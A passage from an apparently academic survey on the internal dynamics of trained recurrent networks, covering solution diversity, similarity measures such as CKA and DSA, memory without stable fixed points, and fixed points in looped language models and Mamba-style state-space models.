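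### Using the measures to detect bias

In *Bias in Intent Detection*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2025) proposed evaluating bias with three state-space measures: the sparsity of the trajectories, the clustering of the final states and the alignment of the readout vectors. These measures could reveal that a network treats some requests differently even when its overall accuracy is high. But in the ATIS results, clustering and alignment didn't always match performance. The network recognized most "aircraft" requests despite poor clustering, and it gave the "quantity" label to the wrong requests even though that class had good clustering and alignment. An audit would still need to count missed requests and wrongly assigned labels for each group of users or requests.

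The 2026 paper also suggests using the distance from a final state to the nearest cluster to detect requests outside the system's scope. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues expect such requests to end in the dense region between the large clusters. But valid requests for meals and distances also end there, so the method could reject the rare requests that the network already handles badly. Four ATIS intents appear only in the test set, and the researchers excluded them as out of scope. Running those requests through the trained GRU would show whether they end in a different region from "meal" requests.

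## Networks that solve the same task in different ways

The ATIS diagnosis came from a single GRU, and several earlier accounts are also each based on a detailed analysis of one network. Training starts from random weights, so a second run on the same data could produce a different mechanism. How often this happens depends on the task, the training method and what counts as a different mechanism.

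### 2,880 networks for each task

Maheswaranathan and colleagues made the best-known case for a shared mechanism in their 2019 study of universality. They built 96 network designs from every combination of four architectures (vanilla RNN, update gate RNN, GRU and LSTM), two activation functions (tanh and ReLU), three sizes and four strengths of L2 penalty. They trained each design from 30 random starting points on each of three tasks: the three-bit flip-flop, the sine-wave generator and context-dependent integration.

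The researchers compared the geometry of the hidden states using singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). They gave two networks the same inputs and kept only the principal components that together account for about 95% of each network's variance. They then found pairs of directions, one in each network, along which the two sets of states were most strongly correlated. The distance between the networks is one minus the average correlation.

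They compared the networks' dynamics using their fixed points. For the flip-flop task, they took each network's graph of fixed points, in which every link gives the probability of moving from one point to another after a small push. They ordered the points by the network's output, so that each memory had the same place in every list, and measured the distance between two networks' tables of probabilities. This comparison ignores where the points lie and how the state's path curves between them.

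| Task | Geometry of the states | Layout of the fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop | differs by architecture and activation function | very similar in all designs |
| Sine wave | differs by architecture and activation function | one point per frequency, with no systematic differences |
| Context-dependent integration | differs by architecture and activation function | a line in each context, whose layout differs by activation function but not strongly by architecture |

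The integration networks also differed in how many modes they used. Vanilla RNNs integrated with a single mode whose eigenvalue was about 1, while the gated networks integrated with many slow modes. Describing them all as having a line attractor is accurate at a coarser level but omits this difference.

The flip-flop result does not cover all the trained networks. Two graphs are comparable only if they have the same number of points, so the researchers discarded every network whose number differed from the most common one. This removed less than 10% of the 2,880 networks, but that could be more than 200, and they are the ones most likely to have a different layout. If the most common number was 27, as in a regular cube, the rule would have excluded Sussillo and Barak's original network, in which the search found 26. Still, over 90% of the networks had the same number of points, which is good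 evidence that ordinary training usually finds the same kind of solution.

### What a similarity score measures

Geometric scores can overstate or understate how similar two networks are. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared trained and untrained vanilla RNNs on the integration task, trained ReLU networks scored as closer to untrained ReLU networks, which can't do the task, than to trained tanh networks. The score depended more on the activation function than on whether the network had been trained.

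Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a related score. If the rows of X and Y are the two networks' states for the same inputs, with the averages subtracted, then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The similarity score is 1 for states that differ at most by a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 for unrelated ones. Directions with more variance count for more. Qian and Pehlevan point out that a network containing a perfect copy of another network's solution can therefore score low if it also has irrelevant activity.

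Suppose a reference network has one unit, with the values 1, 1, −1 and −1 for four inputs. A second network has the same unit and a further unit with the values 3, −3, 3 and −3, which its readout ignores. The CKA between them is only 0.11, although the second network contains the first. SVCCA would detect the shared unit here, but if the ignored unit's values were ±5 instead of ±3, that unit would account for 96% of the variance, and SVCCA would discard the shared unit before comparing the networks.

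Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) compares how the states change. For each network, researchers fit a matrix A that predicts the next state from the present one, usually with some recent history included. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) gives the distance between networks X and Y as

d = min_C ‖A_X − C A_Y C⁻¹‖

where C ranges over all rotations and reflections. Suppose one network has two perpendicular modes with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, and another has the same eigenvalues along rotated axes. Their distance is 0. If the second network's eigenvalues are instead 0.9 and −0.5, so that one mode changes sign at every step, no rotation can make the matrices match and the distance is 1.

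DSA distances also depend on the settings used. Qian and Pehlevan fitted matrices of rank 100 with eight delays, whereas the flip-flop study described below used rank 10 and five delays, so the distances in the two papers are not on the same scale. The fitted linear model summarizes only the trajectories it was fitted to, and may not capture how the network behaves elsewhere.

### Tasks with several common solutions

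Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, found much more variety, even among networks with the same design. Their smallest example had two units and four weights. The state started at (1, 0) and had to be at (0, 1) after 10 units of time. Among 10,000 trained networks, some had a stable fixed point near the target, some circled through the target repeatedly, and some passed through it once on the way to zero. All of these were correct because the task specified the state at only one moment.

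They then trained 400 vanilla RNNs on each of three larger tasks. In one, interval reproduction, the network receives a "ready" pulse and, 20 to 50 steps later, a "set" pulse. It must then wait for the same interval before producing its own pulse. Some networks used separate regions of state space to time the two intervals. Others used the same path for both, and the "set" pulse moved the state back to an earlier point on that path.

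These two methods give the same answers in training but different answers outside it. On a shared path, the state eventually reaches the output even without a "set" pulse, so the network responds too early if the wait is long enough. Networks that used separate regions could behave oddly in other ways, for example by circling indefinitely during the wait.

To count the solutions, Turner and colleagues ran each network for a long time with various inputs, and merged states that had the same output and the same possible pasts and futures. This gave a small graph for each network, somewhat like the automata of the flip-flop section. Four graphs accounted for 93% of the 400 interval-reproduction networks. A classifier could partly predict a network's graph from its activity on ordinary trials, but it confused two types that differed only in what happened after the output pulse. The frequency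 of each type also depended on architecture. The most common type among GRUs did not occur in any of the 400 vanilla networks.

The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest, because Turner and colleagues also tested context-dependent integration and found only differences of degree. They conjecture that the tasks with a universal solution need an informative output at every step, while their own tasks need one only at the end. The behavior of the sentiment networks is consistent with this conjecture even though training scores only their final answer, because a review can end at any word and the network must in effect be able to give an answer at every step.

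Task difficulty and network size may also matter. *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) reports that harder tasks and larger networks each made the dynamics of independently trained RNNs more alike, citing an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025). The effect of difficulty fits the idea that each extra demand rules out some solutions. The effect of size must have a different explanation, because a larger network can implement more solutions, so training must be producing a narrower range of those available.

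A loose training objective leaves more room for networks to solve a task in different ways. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks to switch between four rhythms, and scored only how much of the output's power fell in the right frequency band. The networks switched by changing which units they used, by shifting their average activity or by changing the relative timing of their units. The mechanism for a given pair of rhythms varied from run to run.

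### Training a network to be different

If ordinary training favours one solution, repeating the training many times will not reveal the others. Qian and Pehlevan therefore developed iterative neural similarity deflation, which penalizes networks for resembling one that has already learned the task.

1. Train a reference network in the usual way.
2. Start a new network and run both on the same inputs at every training step.
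3. Remove from each network's activity the part that its readout uses.
4. Measure how well a linear map can predict the reference network's remaining activity from the new network's.
5. Train the new network to reduce its task error plus a small multiple of this score.
6. For a further alternative, penalize similarity to both earlier networks.

With X for the new network's remaining activity and Y for the reference network's, the score is

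S(X, Y) = 1 − min_M ‖XM − Y‖² / ‖Y‖²

The third step is necessary because any two networks that solve the task must produce the same output, and penalizing that shared output would interfere with solving the task. The direction of prediction also matters. In the example with the irrelevant unit, the reference network predicts only 10% of the second network's activity, but the second network predicts the reference perfectly. Adding noise to a copy of the reference therefore can't avoid a penalty on how well the second network predicts the reference.

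For comparison, Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 standard networks on each task, with ten random seeds at each of four initial weight scales. On context-dependent integration, all 40 developed the usual line of slow points in each context. The first penalized network had no such lines. Its state oscillated, the only fixed points found were unstable, and its trajectories in the two contexts differed in shape rather than location. A linear decoder often failed to read the context from its activity, but a nonlinear one succeeded.

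On the flip-flop task, the first alternative had no fixed point that stabilized any of the eight outputs. The second had an unstable fixed point at every corner of the cube. Both networks' outputs were slightly but visibly less steady than the standard network's.

The last task was to remember an angle during a delay. Standard networks store the angle on a ring of fixed points. The first alternative had no ring, and the direction that encoded the angle rotated throughout the delay.

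### Walking away from the eight fixed points

Qian and Pehlevan's alternatives could lie anywhere in weight space. Huang and colleagues instead started from a trained flip-flop network and changed its weights gradually while keeping its outputs nearly the same. They measured the change in output with

L(θ) = ½ E‖f_θ(x) − f_θ₀(x)‖²

where θ₀ holds the original weights, θ the current ones, f the network's output and E the average over inputs. At the start L is zero. For a small change δ in the weights,

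L(θ₀ + δ) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L, and its eigenvalues measure how sharply L rises in each direction. Changing the weights in a direction whose eigenvalue is close to zero has little effect on the output. These directions make up the approximate null space that gives Hessian null space continuation its name.

A simple example is a network with two weights, a and b, and output abx. Both weights start at 1, and the output stays the same as long as their product is 1. The flat direction is (1, −1). A step along it to (1.1, 0.9) gives a product of 0.99, a small error that the second derivatives did not capture. A few steps of gradient descent on L correct it and bring the weights to about (1.104, 0.905). The flat direction is slightly different there, so it has to be computed again before the next step. Many such steps can lead to (2, 0.5), which is far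 from the start but gives the same output.

The flip-flop network had 64 units and 4,611 weights and biases. About 96% of the directions were flat by Huang and colleagues' threshold. They took 600 steps and made 12 corrections after each. If the task error rose above 0.01, they undid the step and tried a shorter one. They could also steer the walk by following the part of another quantity's gradient that lay along the flat directions. The CKA or DSA distance from the original network could serve as that quantity.

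In the walk without steering, a continuous surface with eight regions, one for each memory, replaced the eight stable fixed points. The steered walks changed the number of fixed points and produced other layouts.

The error limit of 0.01 is low but not negligible, since the original training continued until the error fell below 0.00005. For outputs of +1 and −1, a mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, far too small to confuse the two. The networks still got more than 99.9% of their answers right.

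The steered networks differed from the original much more in their representations than independently trained networks did, but less in their weights. Networks with similar weights can therefore use very different mechanisms. When Huang and colleagues resumed ordinary training for 8,000 steps, the error fell but the networks stayed near their new solutions. Gradient descent doesn't return a network to the eight fixed points once it has reached another solution, so the standard solution must be common partly because of where training starts.

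Following the flat directions produced greater differences at any given level of error than adding a penalty on similarity and continuing to train the original network. In one run with the penalty, the error exceeded the limit within 20 steps, and the network acquired nearly all its differences before the error came down again.

Huang and colleagues also alternated their walks with new training runs that penalized similarity to every network found so far. The resulting chain of eight networks included some with fixed-point memories, some with no stable fixed point, and one with more stable fixed points than memories.

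### How a memory survives while the state keeps moving

A memory only has to keep different pasts distinguishable in a way that the readout can use. Add a second unit to the one-bit memory from the flip-flop section:

m_t = tanh(2m_{t-1})

a_t = −tanh(2a_{t-1})

The readout uses only m. If m and a both start at 0.957, a alternates between 0.957 and −0.957 forever while m stays constant. The network has fixed points at m = ±0.957 with a = 0, but they are unstable because any small nonzero value of a doubles in size and changes sign at every step. A search for stable fixed points would find none, yet the network stores a bit as reliably as before.

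Huang and colleagues found much the same arrangement in the network from the undirected walk. Without input, its states formed eight compact points in the directions that the readout uses, but kept drifting within eight separate clusters in the other directions. In their chain of alternatives, the networks without stable fixed points had eigenvalues concentrated near +1 and −1, as in this example, where one part of the state persists and another alternates.

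A network without fixed-point attractors may still have other attractors. In the two-unit example, each memory is a cycle of two states, and the network returns to that cycle after a small disturbance. A search limited to states that stay the same after one update will miss these cycles.

In rotating memories, the part that carries the information also moves. Qian and Pehlevan compare theirs to a theory in which a network stores a value in the phase difference between two oscillations. If both oscillations advance by 30° per step and one starts at 70° while the other starts at 0°, then after ten steps they are at 10° and 300°. Neither phase alone gives the stored value, but their difference, modulo 360°, is still 70°.

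### Long delays, noise and unfamiliar inputs

Networks that give the same answers on ordinary trials can fail in different ways under other conditions. In Huang and colleagues' flip-flop networks, the network steered by CKA recovered less well when the researchers disturbed its hidden state. The one steered by DSA lost its memory during long delays, and its accuracy was the first to fall when pulses became rare. Pulses weaker than those in training caused errors in the DSA-steered and undirected networks before they caused errors in the original. Stronger pulses affected only the undirected network.

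The original network was therefore at least as robust as the alternatives in most of these tests, but the alternatives aren't always worse. In Qian and Pehlevan's tests, standard networks usually did better under training conditions, but with very noisy inputs the second alternative did moderately better on both integration and the flip-flop. On the angle task, the first alternative was clearly better when noise was high and most of the trial was a delay, and clearly worse when the delay was short. Each test compared one penalized network with 40 standard ones, so the results show that such an advantage is possible but not how common it is.

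Huang and colleagues saw a similar advantage in a recurrent network that learned by trial and error to steer a simulated fly to the source of an odour. After a walk through weight space had altered the network's weights, the fly followed the edge of the odour plume instead of heading straight into it, and did about as well as before. The altered network did better than the original when the odour was sparse or the wind changed direction.

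### Small weights or low activity

Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, explain part of this pattern. They studied a linear network that receives a pulse of size z and must output z after a delay τ. Its output at any other time doesn't matter. Among the networks that do this, they looked for those that minimize

total activity + λ × total squared weights

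When λ is large, the best network has small weights and holds the pulse in a single slow mode, like a line attractor. When λ is close to zero, the best network keeps its activity low for most of the delay. It passes the signal through a long chain of modes that amplify it, so the signal becomes large only near the readout. More units allow a longer chain and lower total activity.

Low activity has a price. Let x(t) be the state at time t after a pulse of size 1, and let q(t) give the change in the final output for a small nudge to each unit at that time. In a linear network the final output is the dot product q(t)·x(t), which must equal 1 throughout the delay. The product of the two vectors' lengths is therefore at least 1. If the state has shrunk to a length of 0.1, q has a length of at least 10, and noise in the most sensitive direction reaches the output at least ten times larger. Adding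 this up over time gives

E_x E_q ≥ τ²

where E_x is the total activity and E_q the total sensitivity to noise. No linear network can make both small.

Nonlinear networks followed the same pattern, although the exact formula did not apply to them. With a strong penalty on weights, they stored a binary stimulus in stable fixed points. When the weight penalty fell below a critical value relative to the activity penalty, the stable fixed points disappeared and the networks used precisely timed transient activity, which was more sensitive to noise.

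This seems to conflict with the noise tolerance of some penalized networks in the 2025 paper, but the two papers tested different things. The earlier networks received noise through their inputs and weren't specifically trained to keep their activity low. The later analysis is about noise added to the hidden state. Lacking fixed points doesn't make a network fragile in every respect, and how fragile it is depends on the dynamics it uses instead.

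The networks with low activity also had directions along which activity varied little but had a large effect on the output, like the modifier directions in the sentiment networks. Experimenters have reported such directions in a motor area of the mouse brain. Qian and Pehlevan trained networks to reproduce one summary of those recordings. The networks that matched the data best were trained with noise and an intermediate balance between small weights and low activity. Networks with the smallest weights predicted the later part of the trial poorly.

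### From one network to many

Dissecting one network can show that a mechanism is sufficient for the task and that this network uses it, but it gives little evidence of how common the mechanism is. The 40 standard integration networks give much better evidence. If 7% of networks trained in that way used a different mechanism, a sample of 40 would miss them all only about one time in 18. But this estimate applies only to networks trained in that way, and a small penalty on similarity was enough to produce an exception. The 2,880 networks of the universality study cover far more designs, but they were also trained by ordinary gradient descent on the task error.

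Theory suggests that ordinary training favours simple solutions. Qian and Pehlevan show that, under certain assumptions, gradient descent from small initial weights leads to the single slow mode in their linear memory task. In *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026) trace a related bias to the use of the same weights at every step. In their theory, when the learning signal is strong enough, a recurrent network's states at different times become aligned, even if the training loss depends only on the final output. This alignment does not occur in a feedforward network with separate weights for each layer.

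This preference makes it easier to understand networks trained in the usual way, since an account of one flip-flop network will probably fit the next. But it is a problem for researchers who use trained networks to learn about the brain. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggested that features shared by all architectures are set mainly by the task, and so should also appear in brain circuits that do the same task. The alternative solutions weaken that argument, since thousands of networks can share a feature just because they were trained the same way. Pagan and colleagues had the same problem, as their 1,000 networks covered only a small part of the range of mechanisms compatible with the recordings.

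Deliberately constructed alternatives are more useful for finding out what a task requires. For the flip-flop task, a network needs eight groups of states that the readout can distinguish. Without a pulse, it must stay in the same group for the length of a trial, and the right pulse must move it to another group. It can meet these requirements without eight stable fixed points. The requirements hold only for the inputs and delays that the researchers tested, as the failures on longer delays show. The searches on recurrent networks used small memory, integration and navigation tasks, so it remains open how far a sentiment or topic classifier could depart from its line or simplex and still classify as well.

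## Language models that loop: fixed points across repeated layers

The networks in the earlier sections take one step for each item they read. A looped language model is a transformer that applies the same block of layers several times before it produces each token, so each step is a pass through the block, and the text stays the same during these passes. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) treats depth and generation as separate time axes, which coincide in an ordinary RNN.

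Looping gives a model more computation without more weights. Developers hope that the extra passes will do some of the reasoning that other models write out as text. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters, with two layers that prepare the text, four that loop and two that turn the final state into a prediction (*Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, 2025). Its developers varied the number of loops at random during training, with an average of 32. Ouro, with 1.4 or 2.6 billion parameters, runs its whole stack of layers four times. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced Loopie in *Loop the Loopies!*. It has 20 billion parameters and applies each layer twice before moving on to the next. Two repeats leave a state little time to settle, so fixed points matter more for designs like Huginn and Ouro.

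### The update in depth

The updates look much alike:

| Model | Update | What a step is |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RNN | h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t) | one more word |
| Huginn | h_r = F(h_{r-1}, e) | one more loop over the same text |
| Ouro | h_r = F(h_{r-1}) | one more loop over the same text |

Here r counts loops and e is the prepared text. The state h_r holds one vector per token, and attention inside the block moves information between tokens. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, call Huginn's design a re-read loop because the text enters again at every pass. They call Ouro's a carry loop because the text enters only at the start, and after that only the state carries its information.

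Fixed points, Jacobians, eigenvalues and PCA all carry over. The analysis is simpler in one respect, because e is constant and we don't have to assume that the input is zero. But there is no longer a series of inputs to add up. With x held at 1, the leaky rule from the first section, 0.5h + x, goes from 0 through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 toward 2, and it approaches 2 from any other starting state. The perfect integrator, h + x, goes through 1, 2 and 3 and never settles. The eigenvalue of 1 that lets a sentiment network keep its total would therefore be a fault in a re-read loop that is meant to settle.

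If every starting state of a carry loop led to the same fixed point, the model would eventually give the same answer to every prompt. The loop therefore needs many fixed points, or the model must produce its answer before the state settles.

### A fixed point after every layer

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) looked for fixed points in Ouro-1.4B, Huginn, Parcae (another re-read model) and a Llama model that other researchers had retrofitted with a loop. They gave each model 256 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test set and ran it for 128 loops. After every layer of every loop, they measured how far the model's state was from its state after the same layer in the last loop. Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama settled quickly, while Ouro kept drifting.

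Each layer's output settled to its own fixed point. Suppose a block has two layers, one that turns h into 0.5h + 3 and another that subtracts 1. Starting from 0, the state goes through 3, 2, 4, 3, 4.5 and 3.5, and converges to 5 after the first layer and 4 after the second. The state still changes from one layer to the next, but it repeats the same values on every loop. Blayney and colleagues proved that each layer's output settles in this way whenever the block as a whole reaches a fixed point. In the retrofitted Llama, a PCA plot shows the state tracing the same closed path on every loop.

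Whether a model counts as settled depends on the test. Olszowiec and colleagues counted a token as settled if the last steps of its state were less than a quarter the size of the first. By this standard, 98–100% of tokens settled in re-read loops and 10–19% in Ouro-1.4B, which agrees with the 128-loop measurement. But 93–96% settled in Ouro-2.6B, which ran for only six loops. A state that keeps moving at a fifth of its initial speed would pass this test but never reach a fixed point.

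### Stages that repeat

Researchers divide the layers of an ordinary transformer into rough stages. Some layers mix information between tokens, the middle layers build representations that are useful for other tasks, and the last layers refine the prediction of the next token. Blayney and colleagues measured mixing by how evenly each token spreads its attention over earlier tokens, on a scale from 0 (all attention on a single token) to 1 (an even spread).

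Within each loop, Ouro's mixing changed much as it does from the first layer to the last in an ordinary Llama model, even though Ouro was trained from scratch with loops. Parcae resembled a version of itself trained with only one loop. In the retrofitted Llama, the loop repeated the middle stages of the original model, while the layers outside the loop carried out the first and last stages. Huginn resembled no known ordinary model, and the researchers attribute this to how it rescales its state at every layer.

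These stages repeat partly because the state settles. Attention depends on the state, so once a layer's input stops changing from one loop to the next, its attention pattern must stop changing too. Similar patterns in successive loops are therefore weak evidence that the loops repeat a useful algorithm. The stages' resemblance to those in ordinary models is more informative, because settling alone doesn't determine which stages repeat.

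### Testing stability by changing it

To find out what makes a loop settle, Blayney and colleagues ran 12-layer models with random weights. Models that re-read the text had stable fixed points with most ways of rescaling the state, but not with Ouro's. Without re-reading, every version was unstable. In one of these, the state grew without limit but seemed to converge when the researchers compared its direction with that of a much later state. This happened because a step of a given length turns a long state very little. For example, a sideways step of length 1 turns a state of length 100 by only 0.6°.

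Part of the explanation comes from splitting the update into a linear part and a remainder:

h_r = A h_{r-1} + B e + R(h_{r-1}, e)

If we ignore R, the state settles only when every eigenvalue of A has magnitude below 1. The largest magnitude, called the spectral radius, was between 0.45 and 0.52 in three retrofitted models. It was 0.24 for Huginn, but the formula doesn't strictly apply to that model because of its rescaling. The recurrent Jacobian also includes the slopes of R, so its eigenvalues differ from those of A. Kim (2026), in *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers*, held the spectral radius of A at 0.90 in small models and still found Jacobian eigenvalues that reached or passed 1 for some inputs.

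Blayney and colleagues then replaced A with a single number ρ in a Parcae model with 140 million parameters. They trained versions with ρ from 0.25 to 1, using at most 16 loops, and tested them with up to 128. With ρ = 0.25, the linear part keeps 0.4% of an old state after four loops. This version's stages stayed in place and its prediction error remained steady. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, the stages drifted, and the error rose when the model ran for more loops than in training. Because the versions differed in little else, this is good evidence that stability lets a model run beyond its training range. The researchers leave open whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

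### Does each loop take one reasoning step?

In ordinary text, the correct intermediate state is seldom known. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a puzzle in which every intermediate step has a known answer. The model is given the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order and must name the node that lies a given number of hops from a starting node. Training scored only the written text, so it gave no signal about which nodes the model should pass through internally.

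A four-layer block looped eight times learned the task from all five random starting points. An ordinary 32-layer transformer with eight times as many weights never learned it at the same learning rate, but succeeded four times out of five at a lower rate. Linear classifiers could decode successive nodes of a walk from the looped model's state, at roughly one hop per loop. A model with four loops covered several hops per loop. In the ordinary transformer that had learned the task, the classifiers could not decode any of the nodes in a four-hop walk until the last seven layers.

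To check that the model uses these states, the researchers took the state at the answer position from one run and copied it into another run on the same cycle with a different starting node. In two of three models, copying after the second loop or later always made the model give the first run's answer. In the third, the copy had to come after the sixth loop. The state therefore holds information about the walk, but perhaps not as a simple marker of the current node. If it were such a marker, a model given the state in a run on a different cycle should continue from that node along the new links, and this happened in only one of five models.

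*When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar progression when models had to combine a list of permutations and give the running result at every position. The solved part of the list grew by a constant number of items per loop, and the number of loops allowed during training determined that constant. The table gives results for permutations of four objects.

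| Loops in training for n items | Items per loop needed to finish | Items per loop measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2n | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| n | 1 | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4 | 4.00 |

When the researchers replaced the state at one position partway through, the disruption spread only to later positions that the model had not yet solved. The loops therefore carry out successive steps of a procedure, but how much each loop does depends on training.

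### What decides the operation

The operation can also vary within one model. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained small looped models to follow eight links in a graph and scored only the final answer. Judging by the answer it would have given after each loop, one model advanced mostly one node per loop on one walk and mostly two on another. On both walks, it stayed at the answer after reaching it. Since the weights are the same in every loop, the difference must come from the state.

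To test this, the researchers froze a trained model and inserted a linear map J before one additional loop:

h_{r+1} = F(J(h_r))

They trained one version of J to make the model advance by one node and another to make it advance by two. J changes each token's vector separately, so it can't look up a link in the graph, and the frozen block must do that. On new graphs, the additional loop advanced by one node in 48.2% of cases without J and in 99.6% with the one-node version. With the two-node version, it advanced by two nodes in 98.2% of cases. Changing the state therefore changes what the same weights do next, much as "not" changes a sentiment network's response to "good".

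The selection works largely through attention, which determines which tokens the block takes information from. Wu and colleagues copied only the attention patterns of the block's second layer from a two-step run into a one-step run. This raised the share of two-step answers from 0.1% to 65.9%, and the reverse copy raised the share of one-step answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. They repeated part of the experiment on Ouro-2.6B, fine-tuned to follow an object through a series of transfers. Of 256 questions with eight transfers, the model answered none correctly without J and 251 with it. When they copied only the attention patterns of 16 selected heads from the run with J into the run without it, the model answered 248 correctly.

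These results show that the state can select the operation, but J was added and trained for this purpose, and an unmodified model may seldom visit the states that J creates. How well J works also depends on what the model has already learned. In models trained to advance one node per loop, the one-step map always worked, but the two-step map worked only 13.2% of the time. In models trained only on the final answer, the one-step map worked 66.5% of the time and the two-step map 50.5%. Repeated use also weakened the control, and by the third consecutive loop the one-step map worked only 56.3% of the time.

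The interpretations differ more than the measurements. Sesodia and colleagues describe looped transformers as learning iterative programs and find about one hop per loop in most models with enough loops. Wu and colleagues reject the rule that one loop is one step. But Sesodia's four-loop model did not follow that rule either, and in Zhang's experiments the rule held only when training required it. In all three accounts, a model can take successive steps at a pace that the task does not fix.

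For pretrained language models, the evidence of successive steps is much weaker. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* found little sign of them in Huginn. Sesodia and colleagues suggest this could be because that study read the states with the model's own output layers instead of trained classifiers, and because Huginn's varying number of loops may discourage a fixed pace. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that Ouro's output layer could read the next token from 64–71% of states at the end of a loop, where predictions were scored during training, but from only 1–7% in the middle of one. A state may therefore contain a step that the output layer never learned to read.

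Olszowiec and colleagues asked instead when the model's preferred token stops changing. In six of eight models, the preferred token was already final after the first loop for 76–89% of answer tokens. In LoopUS, a carry loop made from an ordinary model, this share was only 33% after one loop but 96% after two. Only Huginn settled gradually, with 33% after one loop and 90% only after 8 to 11. After one loop, Huginn's text has passed through just eight layers, compared with 14 to 48 in the six models that settled early, which may explain part of the difference. Harder mathematics problems hardly changed the behaviour of any of the loops. Neither result rules out reasoning inside the loop, because most tokens in a written solution follow easily from the text before them, and an average over tokens could hide the few that need several steps.

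### What it means to settle

In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) interpret a fixed point as completed reasoning. On GSM8K, Ouro-1.4B's accuracy after eight loops was 20.47% below its peak. When they fine-tuned the model with random numbers of loops and a penalty on the spectral radius of its Jacobian, the drop shrank to 8.26% and the peak rose. In *Fixed-Point Reasoners*, Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026) stop looping at convergence, so harder puzzles get more loops.

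But a state can settle on a wrong answer. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a small looped network that solves Sudoku puzzles. In some failures, its state converged to a fixed point whose grid was wrong. In some successes, it stayed near one point for many steps and then jumped to the solution. The network also sometimes left correct answers, and on puzzles with only one row or one cell missing, it held the solution only about 75% of the time. Training on partly solved puzzles corrected this and raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%. Also giving the network more attempts, from different versions of the input and different stages of training, raised accuracy to 96.9%, as we would expect if wrong fixed points had been trapping it. *Reasoning on the Simplex* (2026) also reports a few Sudoku puzzles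 that settle to a stable but wrong grid. A rule that stops at convergence would return these grids as answers.

Settling can also be a by-product of how the model was trained. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, trained models with five loops and ran them for 64. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by more than 25% in models trained with gradients through all five loops, but by at most 2% in those trained with gradients through only the last two. Using only the last two loops saves memory and computation, and it also produced fixed points, probably because it trains those loops to predict well from a nearly finished state.

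Kim trained 15 very small looped transformers to decide whether a signal was positive or negative, in some trials removing the signal before the end, and all 15 reached perfect accuracy. Kim then gradually strengthened a signal that contradicted the stored decision. In some networks, the fixed point for that decision merged with a saddle and vanished, as in the one-unit memory when its constant input passes 0.533. Just above the signal strength at which this happens, halving the distance to that strength multiplies the number of loops needed to change the decision by about 1.4. In another network, the fixed point remained but became unstable, and the state circled around it. Which of these happened depended more on the random starting weights than on the share of trials in which the signal disappeared.

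A looped model may find the right answer before its state settles. In *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, Park and Rusch (2026) examined the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and Movahedi's model near their solutions. They used the Jacobian to isolate a slowly decaying oscillation in the state, halved or removed it once, and let the original network continue. The linearization predicted how the rest of the state would respond and how many steps the change would save. In Movahedi's model, the answer stayed the same. However, suppressing the oscillation before the answer had stabilized made performance worse, so the oscillation can be part of the computation early on, even if it later only delays settling.

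Analysis near a fixed point reveals little about how the state got there, because once the state has stopped, skipping a loop changes nothing and the Jacobians of successive loops agree, whatever happened before. Zhang and colleagues trained 64 looped models that were perfect on inputs of familiar length but ranged from complete failure to complete success on longer ones. None of the usual comparisons between loops predicted which models would succeed on longer inputs. In later tests, a model's progress before settling was a better predictor.

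This does not make the fixed point a store of accumulated evidence. In a sentiment network, the position along the line attractor records words that are no longer present, whereas in a re-read loop the text remains present and determines where the state settles. Olszowiec and colleagues added noise to the starting state. Noise fifty times the size of the state hardly affected re-read models, but a line attractor would have preserved any part of the noise that lay along the line. In carry loops, noise four times the size of the state reduced the output to broken or unrelated text, because it damaged the model's only copy of the prompt. A loop can use fixed points as memory, as Kim's networks did, but those networks needed memory because the signal disappeared.

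### State-space models and their decay rates

State-space models such as Mamba return to the clock of words. In simplified form, each recurrent layer computes

h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t

where A_t is diagonal and both matrices depend on the layer's current input. For a given sequence of inputs, the update is exactly linear in the state. The amount that remains of an earlier contribution is the product of the later decay factors, so finding it requires neither a search for fixed points nor a linearization. *Mamba Modulation* (2025) shows that all 48 layers of a Mamba model have some eigenvalues near 1 and others near 0. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) identifies layers 16 and 17 of a trained model as ones that tend to retain information for a long time.

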